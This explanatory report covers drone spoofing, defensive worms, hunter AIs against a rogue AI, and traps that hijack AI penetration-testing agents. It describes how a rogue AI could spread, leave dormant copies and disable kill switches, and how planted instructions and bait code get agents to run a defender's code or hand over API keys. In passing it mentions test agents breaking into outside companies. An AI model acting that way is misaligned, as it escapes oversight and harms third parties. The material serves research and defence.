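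Six months earlier, in December 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone, with little damage. An Iranian engineer said Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head home on autopilot, and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts suggested Iran could have jammed those too, if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS. Others pointed out that the RQ-170 relied mainly on inertial navigation, which estimates a position from the aircraft's own movements. US officials said they had lost control of a drone but did not confirm Iran's explanation.

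Encryption and inertial navigation are still two of the main protections against spoofing. Inertial estimates become less accurate over a long flight, so the drone needs another way to check its position, such as comparing its camera's view of the ground with a map. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends research on simple cryptographic checks for consumer drones and on groups of drones that compare their observations. It also reports that spoofing has disrupted US border patrol drones near Mexico, so defenders' own drones also need this protection.

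### Spoofing over Ukraine

A defender can make a drone miss its target without steering it precisely. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly long distances to a programmed location, and Ukraine interferes with their navigation. Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yuriy Ihnat, said that on some nights electronic warfare neutralises nearly half of the drones launched (Reuters, *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone*, 2026).

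The rate was similar in late 2024. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) relays an analysis of air force data by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group. Ukraine reported 23 of 105 drones "lost" to electronic warfare on 2 October 2024, or 22%, and the share rose to 45% over October and November.

These figures all come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in reporting success and can't always know why a drone failed to arrive. "Electronic warfare" includes jamming as well as spoofing, and some of the lost drones may have broken down. Many were cheap decoys, whose loss matters less than that of armed drones. The air force's deputy commander, Pavlo Yelizarov, announced a new way of tracking Shaheds in April 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026) reports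 that under the old one, a drone could vanish from the statistics by crossing into another region.

Spoofing may even bring some Shaheds down intact. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) claims that false signals have tricked some into landing. The air force's totals are not enough to confirm this because they combine drones that were shot down with those that were "suppressed". In one attack in December 2025, the combined figure was 417 out of 466 drones.

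Deception can be useful even if it doesn't stop every drone. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes electronic warfare as a way to get more out of air defences when interceptors are scarce. But Ukraine increasingly relies on destroying drones physically. An air force commander told Reuters in April 2026 that interceptor drones were bringing down 40% of Russia's long-range attack drones, up from around 25% in winter.

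### Drones that cross a border

Russia also jams and spoofs satellite signals, partly to protect the Baltic ports that Ukraine attacks. Since March 2026, Ukrainian drones have repeatedly strayed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

On 25 March a Ukrainian drone hit the chimney of a power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Nobody was hurt. Estonia's military commander was fairly confident that the drone carried explosives, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Another drone had exploded in Latvia about an hour earlier. In May a drone crashed near an oil storage site in the Latvian city of Rezekne, and the political row that followed led the prime minister to announce her resignation, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became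 a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

NATO jets have since shot down drones over Estonia and Latvia. At least four more entered Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). One warning to take shelter covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people.

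The origin of several of these drones is well established. Estonia's security service identified the one that hit the power station as Ukrainian, and Ukraine has apologised for a number of the incidents. Why the drones strayed is clearer in some cases than in others. Estonia's military said that the drone a Romanian jet shot down on 19 May was flying amid heavy Russian spoofing and jamming (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). Latvia's military blamed Russian electronic warfare for a drone shot down on 14 August. But a Latvian commander said only that the drone that exploded in March had probably veered off course or met electronic interference. Some of Ukraine's targets are 1,000 kilometres from its territory, and a small navigational error can become a large one over that distance even without Russian interference.

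Accounts differ on whether Russia sends the drones across the border on purpose. Ukraine's foreign minister said in May that investigations had proved it does, according to Rushton's *NATO jets shoot down drone over Latvia*. In March, Western officials described the incursions as accidents, and Military Times considered it unclear whether they were more than a by-product of Russia's defences. The Texas experiment suggests that aiming a spoofed drone at a particular power station would be very difficult, but pushing it in the general direction of Estonia would take much less precision.

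Russia says instead that the Baltic states let Ukraine use their airspace or territory for its attacks. The Baltic states and Ukraine deny this, and Russia has published no convincing evidence. Such accusations make it easier for a state to mistake an accident for an attack.

### Flights and shipping

False satellite signals reach every receiver in range, including those on airliners. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes pilots hearing an automatic warning to pull up while flying at a safe height, because a spoofed position wrongly places the aircraft near a mountain. Spoofing can also shift the map on the cockpit screen by miles and disrupt the clocks and weather radar. The president of an international pilots' association worries that crews who hear many false warnings will stop trusting real ones.

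Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the UN's civil aviation agency that Russian interference had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). In April, it affected more than 27% of flights in the region. Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). There were 379 cases in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. Losses of GPS signal have also risen more widely, from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, according to *Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association.

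Spoofing is harder to count than signal loss because crews may not notice or report it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) knew of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport, when pilots have the least time to deal with a wrong position. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays those figures, also quotes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times more common than reported.

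Aircraft have other ways to navigate, including inertial systems and ground-based radio beacons, and Latvia's authorities say flights remain safe. EASA agrees that aircraft can fly safely without satellite navigation but warns that they then have fewer backups if something else goes wrong.

Not all of this interference is drone defence. Humphreys, one of the researchers in the 2012 test, said in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) that signals from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad and the Estonian border, were more likely to be offensive than defensive. Ukraine has since increased its drone attacks around the Baltic, which gives Russia a stronger defensive motive there.

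Ships use the same satellite signals, and EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) lists shipping and emergency services among those exposed. Official figures are much scarcer for ships than for aircraft, so the harm to shipping is hard to judge. Stray drones have also disrupted shipping directly, as in August 2026, when Finland temporarily restricted sea and air traffic in the eastern Gulf of Finland as a precaution, according to LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*.

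### Taking over the controls

A defender can avoid most of this harm by taking over the drone's control link, because the false signal is addressed to one drone. A remotely piloted drone and its controller exchange short radio messages in an agreed format, called a protocol. In a simple protocol, the drone may recognise its controller only by an identifying number sent with every message. Such weak identification, which the Coreflood botnet also had, lets a defender who knows the protocol listen for the number, imitate the controller with a stronger signal and order the drone to land.

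If the takeover works, the defender gets an intact drone at a place of their choosing, and its stored data may help to identify the pilot. But the defender needs to know each model's protocol, and a manufacturer can block the takeover by making the drone check commands against a secret key before it follows them.

When takeover fails, a defender can still jam the link. Many drones respond to a lost link by landing or flying home, and one that navigates home by satellite is then vulnerable to spoofing. The Iranian engineer described this sequence.

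A fibre-optic cable defeats both methods. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures as light. The drone doesn't receive commands by radio, so a defender has no radio signal to imitate or jam, but it can fly only as far as the cable reaches. A drone that chooses its own route and target needs no link at all, so a defender has none to take over.

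Other drones depend on a communications service whose owner can cut them off, as an AI provider can block an attacker's account. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) found that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit distant supply lines. But ISW did not expect the block to end the campaign, because Russia was looking for alternatives and already used mesh networks, in which drones or ground stations relay messages to one another.

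### Fooling the camera

An attacker can mislead a drone through its camera even if the drone ignores every radio signal. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person automatically. The drone draws a box around the person in the first picture, then looks for the same person in each new one. It keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. It treats a shrinking box as a sign that the person is moving away, and flies closer.

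The researchers printed umbrellas with patterns that made the drone's tracking box shrink onto part of the umbrella. In the most effective design, the camera picked up finer details as the drone approached, and these kept shrinking the box. The drone would therefore keep approaching until someone could catch it with a net gun or hit it with the umbrella.

In the first physical test, the researchers knew which tracking software they had to fool. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella and stopped when the box returned to its original size. With the best design, which the researchers had made for two tracking models, the drone came within half a metre of the umbrella from all seven starting distances on both models. They also report success rates of up to 100% for getting the drone within nine metres, the range of a net gun, but these mean less because some trials started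 closer than that.

The researchers then flew three consumer drones whose software they did not know, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting 12 metres away, came within net range in six flights but never close enough to collide. Two lighter drones, which normally follow from about two metres, crashed in six and eight of their ten flights. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones. Its pattern looked roughly like a standing person, which other trackers are more likely to recognise. The design that had done best in the first test failed here because it was too closely fitted to the software it was made for.

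*Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that directs sound at a drone camera's stabilised mount to make the drone lose its target and follow something else. The attack needs no pattern to disturb the camera. It worked in 60% of attempts against the built-in tracking of an industrial drone in flight, again without knowledge of its software, but real-world noise made it less reliable. The experiments used sound sources both touching the equipment and at a distance, but a defender facing a hostile drone could use only a distant source.

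Neither experiment involved a military drone, which may fly faster, see in infrared or attack from much further away. The umbrella would endanger the person holding it if the drone carried explosives, because it pulls the drone towards them. A defender would have to put the pattern on a decoy at a distance from people. The law of war generally allows decoys and camouflage, but not misusing the red cross emblem to stop a drone from attacking.

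A drone that navigates by camera and picks its own target has no satellite signal or control link for a defender to falsify, so the defender has to deceive its vision system, which is currently harder. Every civilian GPS receiver uses the same public signal, so one transmitter can mislead many kinds of drone, whereas most of the umbrellas failed on software they were not designed for. A defender might have to capture a drone and study its vision system first, and the attacker could then change that system with an update. Without a link to an operator, though, the attacker cannot correct the drone when it locks onto the wrong target, which could be a passer-by.

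## Counter-programs that spread, and AI sent to hunt AI

A defensive program that spreads by itself can be as hard to correct as a drone with no link to its operator. It is attractive because it reaches machines that their owners have not repaired. It enters through the flaw that a hostile program used, removes that program and closes the flaw, without waiting for the owner. People have tried versions of this since at least 2003, and researchers now discuss sending one AI across the internet to hunt another.

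### Welchia

The Blaster worm began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had published a patch in mid-July, but many computer owners had not installed it. A week later a second worm, Welchia, used the same flaw to enter computers and remove Blaster.

Naraine's *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (2003) reports that Welchia deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and then restarted the computer. It looked for more machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is at a given address. It could also get in through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software, so it reached companies that had already patched the flaw Blaster used.

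The pings did most of the damage. Infected machines sent so many that they crowded out ordinary traffic, and some companies' staff could not reach important systems. According to Symantec, an antivirus company, the congestion also kept staff from cleaning up after Blaster.

Welchia, a worm meant as a remedy for Blaster, harmed the US Navy and the Department of Veterans Affairs more than Blaster had. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, but Welchia brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused problems, and Welchia was on thousands of Navy machines by the time Symantec had an update that could detect it. The Department of Veterans Affairs had also coped with Blaster, but its network could not handle the load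 from Welchia, as Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports.

In September, Welchia got into the State Department's network. Staff closed the connections between Washington and the embassies while they checked for damage, and restoring everything took nine hours. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reports that embassies could not run background checks on visa applicants during that time. The database for these checks held more than 12.8 million records, including the names of at least 78,000 suspected terrorists, according to CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*. The department found no sign that Welchia had damaged anything, but staff who find an unknown worm can't tell that its author meant well, so they have to treat it as an attack.

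Welchia, a worm meant to remove the Blaster worm, forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand, according to Smarter MSP. After reading that three-quarters of the Navy's network had been unusable, Weaver (2003), a worm researcher at Berkeley, wrote on a security mailing list that the news should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Welchia also failed to eliminate Blaster, which was still infecting new machines a year later.

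### Hajime and BrickerBot

In 2016, criminals used a botnet called Mirai to flood websites with some of the largest volumes of traffic then on record. Mirai took over cameras, routers and other household devices by logging in with default passwords that the owners had never changed. Two other programs targeted the same kinds of devices.

The Hajime botnet took over devices and closed some of the routes other programs could use to get in. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, tracked it from December 2016. By the time of their study, Hajime had not attacked anyone, and some observers suspected its author was a well-meaning hacker.

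Hajime's protection is temporary. Hajime typically stayed on a device for about five hours, and the researchers inferred that owners often restart their devices and Hajime then infects them again. A restart therefore seems to reopen the routes that Hajime had closed, and Mirai may get in before Hajime returns. Closing the routes also doesn't fix the default password or the faulty software.

Hajime's author can also send it new code. In March 2018, the author added a way to break into routers, taken from leaked CIA tools, and the number of active devices almost immediately doubled to about 95,000. The devices pass updates directly to one another, so the police have no central server to seize. The list of updates carries a digital signature, so a defender probably could not do what the US government did with Coreflood and send a false order to stop. If the author turned hostile, or someone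 stole the signing key, Hajime could become another Mirai.

BrickerBot destroyed devices so that Mirai could not use them. According to the security company F5, it overwrote their firmware, the built-in software a device needs to run. BrickerBot's author, known as The Janit0r, claimed in the farewell statement *Internet Chemotherapy* (2017) to have disabled more than 10 million devices in 13 months, but F5 had no data to confirm this.

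The Janit0r also claimed to have worked from hundreds of thousands of hijacked routers belonging to internet providers, and to have disabled a few hundred thousand modems in India. According to the statement, an attack on Latin American networks left a few million mobile phone users in Venezuela without service. Loeb (2017) supports at least part of the Indian account, reporting that malware cut off thousands of customers of the provider BSNL for an extended period. India and China were in a tense dispute at the time, and The Janit0r claimed responsibility publicly for fear that people would blame China.

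BrickerBot may have reduced attacks for a while. The Janit0r cited a report by Akamai, a company that carries internet traffic, showing that very large traffic floods fell by 89% between early 2016 and early 2017. F5 also saw a lull in attacks on household devices in 2017 and suggested that programs like BrickerBot or Hajime might be the cause. But neither observation separates BrickerBot's effect from the effects of other changes, such as providers securing their networks.

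The Janit0r called the project only a "temporary band-aid", and a new version of Mirai was spreading fast when the project ended. F5 points out that an owner whose device stops working may buy another that is just as insecure. In India, a newspaper reported that BSNL's modems were still vulnerable after customers had reset them. Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* notes that the Janit0r also published the attack code, which gave other criminals a chance to use it.

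### The cost of starting late

A counter-program usually starts late, because someone first has to notice the original, study it and write a response. Suppose each program starts from one machine and doubles every ten minutes, and the counter-program starts an hour after the original. An hour is six doublings, so the original has 2⁶ = 64 machines when the counter-program has one.

After that, both grow at the same rate and slow down equally as vulnerable machines run out, so the original keeps 64 times as many machines. By the end, the counter-program has reached only one machine in 65 first, or about 1.5%. Of 65,000 vulnerable machines, it would protect 1,000 and the original would take the other 64,000.

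For a delay *D* and a doubling time *T*, the counter-program's share is

1 / (1 + 2^(D/T))

| Delay, with doubling every ten minutes | Original's lead | Share the counter-program reaches first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 to 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 1 in 9 |
| 1 hour | 64 to 1 | 1 in 65 |
| 2 hours | 4,096 to 1 | 1 in 4,097 |

The calculation assumes that both programs can infect the same machines and find them equally fast, and that whichever gets in first keeps the other out. It also assumes that nobody patches or disconnects a machine while the programs are spreading, and that plenty of vulnerable machines remain when the counter-program starts.

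Doubling every ten minutes is realistic, since Blaster doubled about every nine minutes in its first few hours. But the other assumptions did not hold for Welchia. It started a week after Blaster, which had long since stopped growing, so by the formula it should have gotten no machines. But Blaster had missed many vulnerable machines and left the flaw open on those it had infected, so Welchia could infect both groups.

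If a counter-program can clean machines that the original has taken and keep the original from returning, a late start delays it but doesn't reduce the number of machines it can eventually reach. Starting from one machine and doubling every ten minutes, it would need 16 doublings, or at least two hours and 40 minutes, to cover 65,000 machines. During that time, the original could steal or destroy whatever it found.

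A counter-program could also make up for a late start by spreading faster. If it doubled every five minutes, it would catch up an hour after its release, when each program had 4,096 machines. But a worm generally finds targets faster by sending more search traffic, and Welchia's search traffic overwhelmed the Navy's network.

The defender could instead start from many machines at once. In the example, starting from 64 would cancel out the hour's delay. If The Janit0r's account is true, BrickerBot ran from far more machines than that, but they were other people's routers.

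### RAND's digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

An AI that had copied itself across the internet would be harder to remove than Blaster. It might patch the machines it took over, shutting out any counter-program that relied on the same flaw, and it could change its methods when attacked. RAND, a US research organisation, has studied how governments might respond, partly through the crisis exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

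*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) examines how the United States could respond to a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. It considers only responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

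One option is to release AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two kinds, both narrow models with little or no ability to act on their own initiative.

"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would be like a pest released into an ecosystem that another species is taking over. Vermeer credits the idea to his colleague Edward Geist, who originally imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation into real computers.

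For this to work, the vermin would need to be able to hack into new systems and stay there. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume that defenders would have this technology, because the rogue AI would presumably have it already. But he also has to assume that the rogue AI has not secured its machines against the vermin.

The vermin would also have to rewrite themselves to suit new systems and survive the rogue AI's attempts to delete them. Vermeer is less sure they could do this, since a sufficiently capable AI might adapt faster. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but he treats it as optional because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

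Even if the vermin succeeded, they would take computing power from the machines' owners as well as from the rogue AI. They would overload machines on purpose, and on a much larger scale than Welchia, which overloaded networks by accident. They also would not delete the rogue AI, so it could recover once they were gone.

A "hunter/killer" AI would spread from system to system to find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Like the vermin, it would have to be able to break into systems and stay there. It would also have to defeat an opponent that adapts and has substantial computing power, while remaining under human control or reliably acting in people's interests.

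Vermeer suspects that no hunter could meet both of those last requirements. A restricted hunter may lose to a rogue AI that has no restrictions, but if people give the hunter as much independence as the rogue AI, they may lose control of it too. He considers using another AI to supervise the hunter, but that might also slow it down.

His best argument for the hunter is that it could have more computing power. The rogue AI might have to steal capacity from scattered devices and get past their defences, while the hunter could use whole data centres that its operators had set aside. The extra computing power might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided that more computing power does make an AI more capable. The hunter would also have a large base from the start, though a rogue AI that had already taken over data centres would have the same advantage.

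Vermeer concludes that both tools are highly speculative and could cause new harm, including by escaping control themselves. He still thinks they are more likely to work than the paper's other two options, which are shutting down the internet and setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The AI tools rank higher mainly because the alternatives are so bad. An internet shutdown would at best contain a rogue AI, and the pulse could cripple power supplies and provoke nuclear retaliation. Nobody has built and tested either AI tool, so the ranking rests on Vermeer's reasoning.

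### Limits on a hunter

The conflict Vermeer describes comes from what the job requires. A rogue AI could move to a new machine in the time it takes a person to approve the hunter's next step, so the hunter would have to make many decisions alone. It would also need to break into unfamiliar machines and resist the rogue AI's attempts to delete it. If it then misidentified its target, people would have the same difficulties stopping it as they had with the rogue AI.

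A hunter AI does not need the broad goals that would make a rogue AI so dangerous. Its makers could give it one narrow purpose, have it delete itself after a set time and confine it to certain machines. Each limit would make it less dangerous, but the worms show that each has a drawback or a gap.

Welchia caused outages even though its task, removing Blaster and installing a patch, was about as narrow as a worm's could be. Its search for machines to patch overloaded the networks. The Navy had also been deliberately delaying the patch until it could test it, and Welchia skipped that step. A narrow task does not confine an AI agent either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and WorkOS were only supposed to be taking tests.

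Welchia was also set to delete itself on 1 January 2004, according to Smarter MSP, about four and a half months after its release. By then it had disrupted the Navy, Air Canada and the State Department. A one-week limit would probably have spared the State Department, but not the Navy, whose network slowed down within days of the release. An expiry date would have helped even less with BrickerBot, because the devices it had destroyed would have stayed broken.

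A short life also makes a hunter less effective. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a rogue AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to start again once people relax their countermeasures. Such copies could outlast a hunter that expired after a week. When a protective program such as Hajime disappears without repairing the underlying flaw, the device is open again to any program that finds it. A hunter that can rewrite its own code could also remove its expiry date.

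Limiting which systems a hunter can reach would do more to protect bystanders, and it is technically possible. Hajime's search skips the addresses of the US Department of Defense, the US Postal Service and a few large companies. But a list like this protects only the places its author thought of. After one round of attacks, the Janit0r realised that some of the devices had logins suggesting they belonged to airports.

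A hunter could instead enter only machines that the rogue AI had already infected. It would have to find them, though, and Welchia did its damage while searching. The police operations that removed malware through the malware's own channel avoided this problem because infected machines contacted the police's servers themselves. A rogue AI might not have a channel that defenders could take over.

The safest version would not spread by itself. Defenders would run it on networks whose owners had agreed. They would enforce its limits from outside, for instance by controlling which machines it could connect to, so that it could not remove those limits by rewriting its own code. Gruetzemacher's framework lists the use of a "countermeasure AI" among its mildest responses to a hostile AI, alongside closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. A confined tool could fit into that group, but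 Vermeer's hunter, which spreads around the world, is a much more drastic measure.

A confined hunter would be most useful early on, while the rogue AI was still on a few known networks. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. By then the rogue AI could retreat to any network where the hunter was not allowed. The defenders would have to let the hunter follow, at the risk of losing control of both systems, or accept that the hunter could not fully remove the rogue AI.

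## Breaking into the attacker's machines, and what the law allows

A defender can reach an attacker's machine without releasing a program that spreads. A trap can get an attacking agent to run the defender's code on its operator's computer or reveal the operator's access keys. Both are forms of hacking back, and a private company that tries either may commit the same offence as the intruder.

### Running the defender's code

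In Mantis's active mode, the planted text gives the agent a command to run. If the agent runs it, the attacker's machine opens a connection that lets the defender control the machine. Mantis checks that the connection works and can then hand it to a person or an automated control server. Because models often rejected an obviously hostile command, Pasquini and colleagues used one whose purpose was harder to see.

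With the file server as the decoy, the active mode succeeded in a total of 148 of 150 runs in the published results, slightly more than the tarpit's 143. The active mode succeeds more easily because the agent only has to make one mistake, whereas the tarpit has to hold it for the rest of the run. A defender who gains control this way could study the attacker's tools, stop the attack or move further into the attacker's network.

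The same trick can work on legitimate testers' agents. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested CAI, an open-source penetration-testing agent made by Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. They set up web servers for CAI to test, hid instructions in the pages in 14 ways, and tried each way ten times. The servers hijacked the agent in 128 of 140 attempts, in about 20 seconds on average. CAI labelled the servers' replies as data, but the researchers thought the label sometimes made the model trust the text more.

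They then added filters for suspicious text and commands, and none of the 140 attempts worked. But the filters' designers already knew those 14 attacks, so the result doesn't show how well CAI would resist a new one.

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted orders had mostly stopped working on the leading models by 2026. Its technique uses bait instead of orders. A honeypot offers something that looks valuable, along with a program the agent needs in order to use it. The agent copies the program to its own machine, inspects it, finds nothing openly malicious and runs it. The program does what its documentation promises, but it also gives the defender access to that machine. The researchers built BlackSea, a free defensive tool that plants files altered in this way.

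They tested three of these honeypots against ten penetration-testing tools, each running on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The planted code ran in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%), which was every run except the four in which the model refused to start the penetration test.

This is much stronger evidence than the Mantis results, because the models are recent and the agents knew they were in an untrusted environment. But the honeypot was the only target, so the test cannot show how often an agent would choose the bait over a real service next to it. AgentTrap did place its bait beside a real flaw, and the bait gave that flaw little protection. The researchers also rebuilt the tools in a common framework instead of running the originals, and they did not include ARTEX. They work for Cracken, which sells an AI security-testing product that competes with some of the tools they tested.

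### Capturing the attacker's keys

AgentTrap tries to obtain the attacker's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer to an AI provider. Once an agent has probed the bait for long enough, AgentTrap sends a reply claiming that the next step requires such a key. The agent may then look for one on its own machine and send it.

Wang and colleagues captured a key in nine of 48 runs (18.8%). A simpler version that always asked after three exchanges captured five, and a fixed reply captured none. All nine keys came from two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent. These two gave up the key in all six runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in three of six on the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

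CAI's instructions to its model include checking replies for malicious content, but CAI still sent its key in five of six runs. The request looked like an ordinary part of the attack, much as BlackSea's files look like ordinary tools. The Claude models running three other agents identified the request as an attempt to steal a key and refused.

A defender can report a captured key to the provider, which can look up the account and close it. This could stop an attack without anyone entering the attacker's machine. But logging in with the key to look around would be a separate intrusion, and if the attacker had stolen the key, the defender would be breaking into another victim's account.

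### What a sandbox keeps out of reach

Strix, another agent that Wang and colleagues tested, was safe from the key trap because it runs its attack tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, and keeps the key outside. Its model could not have read the key even if it had tried to send it.

Many sandboxes are weaker than this. Pasquini and colleagues examined 12 penetration-testing tools to see how far a defender could get after the agent ran the planted code. Three had no sandbox, so the defender would reach the operator's computer immediately. Including those three, the researchers found a way to reach that computer in ten of the tools, all except Strix and Artemis.

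The weaknesses come partly from the work these tools do. Some network scanners need low-level access to the machine's network connection, and developers often grant it to the whole sandbox, sometimes with other privileges the sandbox doesn't need. Several tools also let the command runner write to files that the agent's controller uses, or send the controller orders over a shared network. Code planted in the command runner can therefore take over the controller, which holds the keys and may remain after the sandbox is wiped.

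The researchers propose a stricter design that assumes the agent will eventually run hostile code. Commands run in a disposable container with no keys or shared folders. Programs that need special privileges run separately and accept only a few fixed requests. All traffic passes through a checkpoint that the agent cannot reconfigure.

If an attacker used this design, BlackSea's code might run every time, but the defender could only see what was in the container and perhaps disrupt the current attack. The defender would not reach the operator's files, other targets' data or the model account, and the operator could delete the container and start again. Even if the code escaped the container, it might reach only a rented server or a hijacked computer whose owner is innocent.

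### Private defenders

The Stack, a trade publication, advised its readers to speak to a lawyer before deploying Mantis. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or to knowingly transmit a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally cause unauthorised damage. Damage includes making data or a system unavailable. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet, including the attacker's.

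Police and intelligence agencies have an exemption for lawfully authorised work, but victims have none for self-defence. When a criminal emails malware to someone, the access is not authorised just because the recipient opens it. The same objection applies to a defender who argues that the attacker's agent chose to run the planted program.

Congress made a similar distinction in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act authorised companies to take defensive measures on their own networks, but excluded measures that give unauthorised access to someone else's system or substantially harm it.

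Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, tried to loosen the law with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given victims of an attack a defence against criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt an ongoing attack or watch the attacker's behaviour. They would have had to notify the FBI first. They could not have destroyed other people's data on the machine or recklessly caused injury or financial loss, and anyone they harmed could still have sued. Neither version got out of committee.

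The idea returned in a different form in August 2025, when Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. The bill would let the president commission private operators against foreign cybercriminals. In a cyber strategy published in March 2026, the White House promised companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. But a strategy cannot create an exception to a criminal statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed Schweikert's bill or any other that would legalise hacking back. For a company considering Mantis's active mode, the law appears unchanged since 2017.

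In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. That wording fits a trap that gets an agent to give access to its operator's machine. A separate offence covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing it. Consent must come from someone entitled to control the computer, and a good motive is no defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report security flaws. Such a defence would not cover someone who takes over an attacker's machine.

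### Court orders and government powers

As a lawful alternative, companies can ask a court to act on infrastructure within its reach. In 2010 Microsoft acted against the Waledac botnet without having to enter anyone's computer. It sued the botnet's unidentified operators, and a federal court in Virginia ordered the company that runs the .com registry to cut off 277 domain names.

The FBI can go further with a warrant. Since December 2016, the federal rules of criminal procedure have let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, or of a computer with a location hidden by technical means. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove intruders' backdoors from hundreds of US computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. It also relied on warrants to remove PlugX, whereas the police operation against Emotet drew on the laws of several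 countries.

Warrants work better against malware that stays on the same machines for weeks than against an agent that can break into a cloud account in minutes. They can still help against such an agent if investigators can find the server it works from and the operator keeps using that server. A US warrant also doesn't make a search lawful in another country.

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defence, meant to allow a faster response. They let the police enter and disable servers used in a serious attack, including servers abroad. In the gravest cases, such as a highly organised attack from abroad on essential services, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to act. The police or military normally need approval from a new independent commission, but they can act first and report afterwards if there is no time to get it.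 They must consult the foreign minister before acting against servers abroad.

The laws also let the government collect and analyse some internet traffic data, such as addresses and times, to find the attackers' servers, but they do not let it read the contents of messages. The government planned to start using the power to disable servers in October 2026. Private companies must report incidents under the new system but gain no right to hack back.

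### Countermeasures between states

If Japanese officials disable a server in another country, international law applies as well as Japanese law. The usual guide is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts rely on them heavily.

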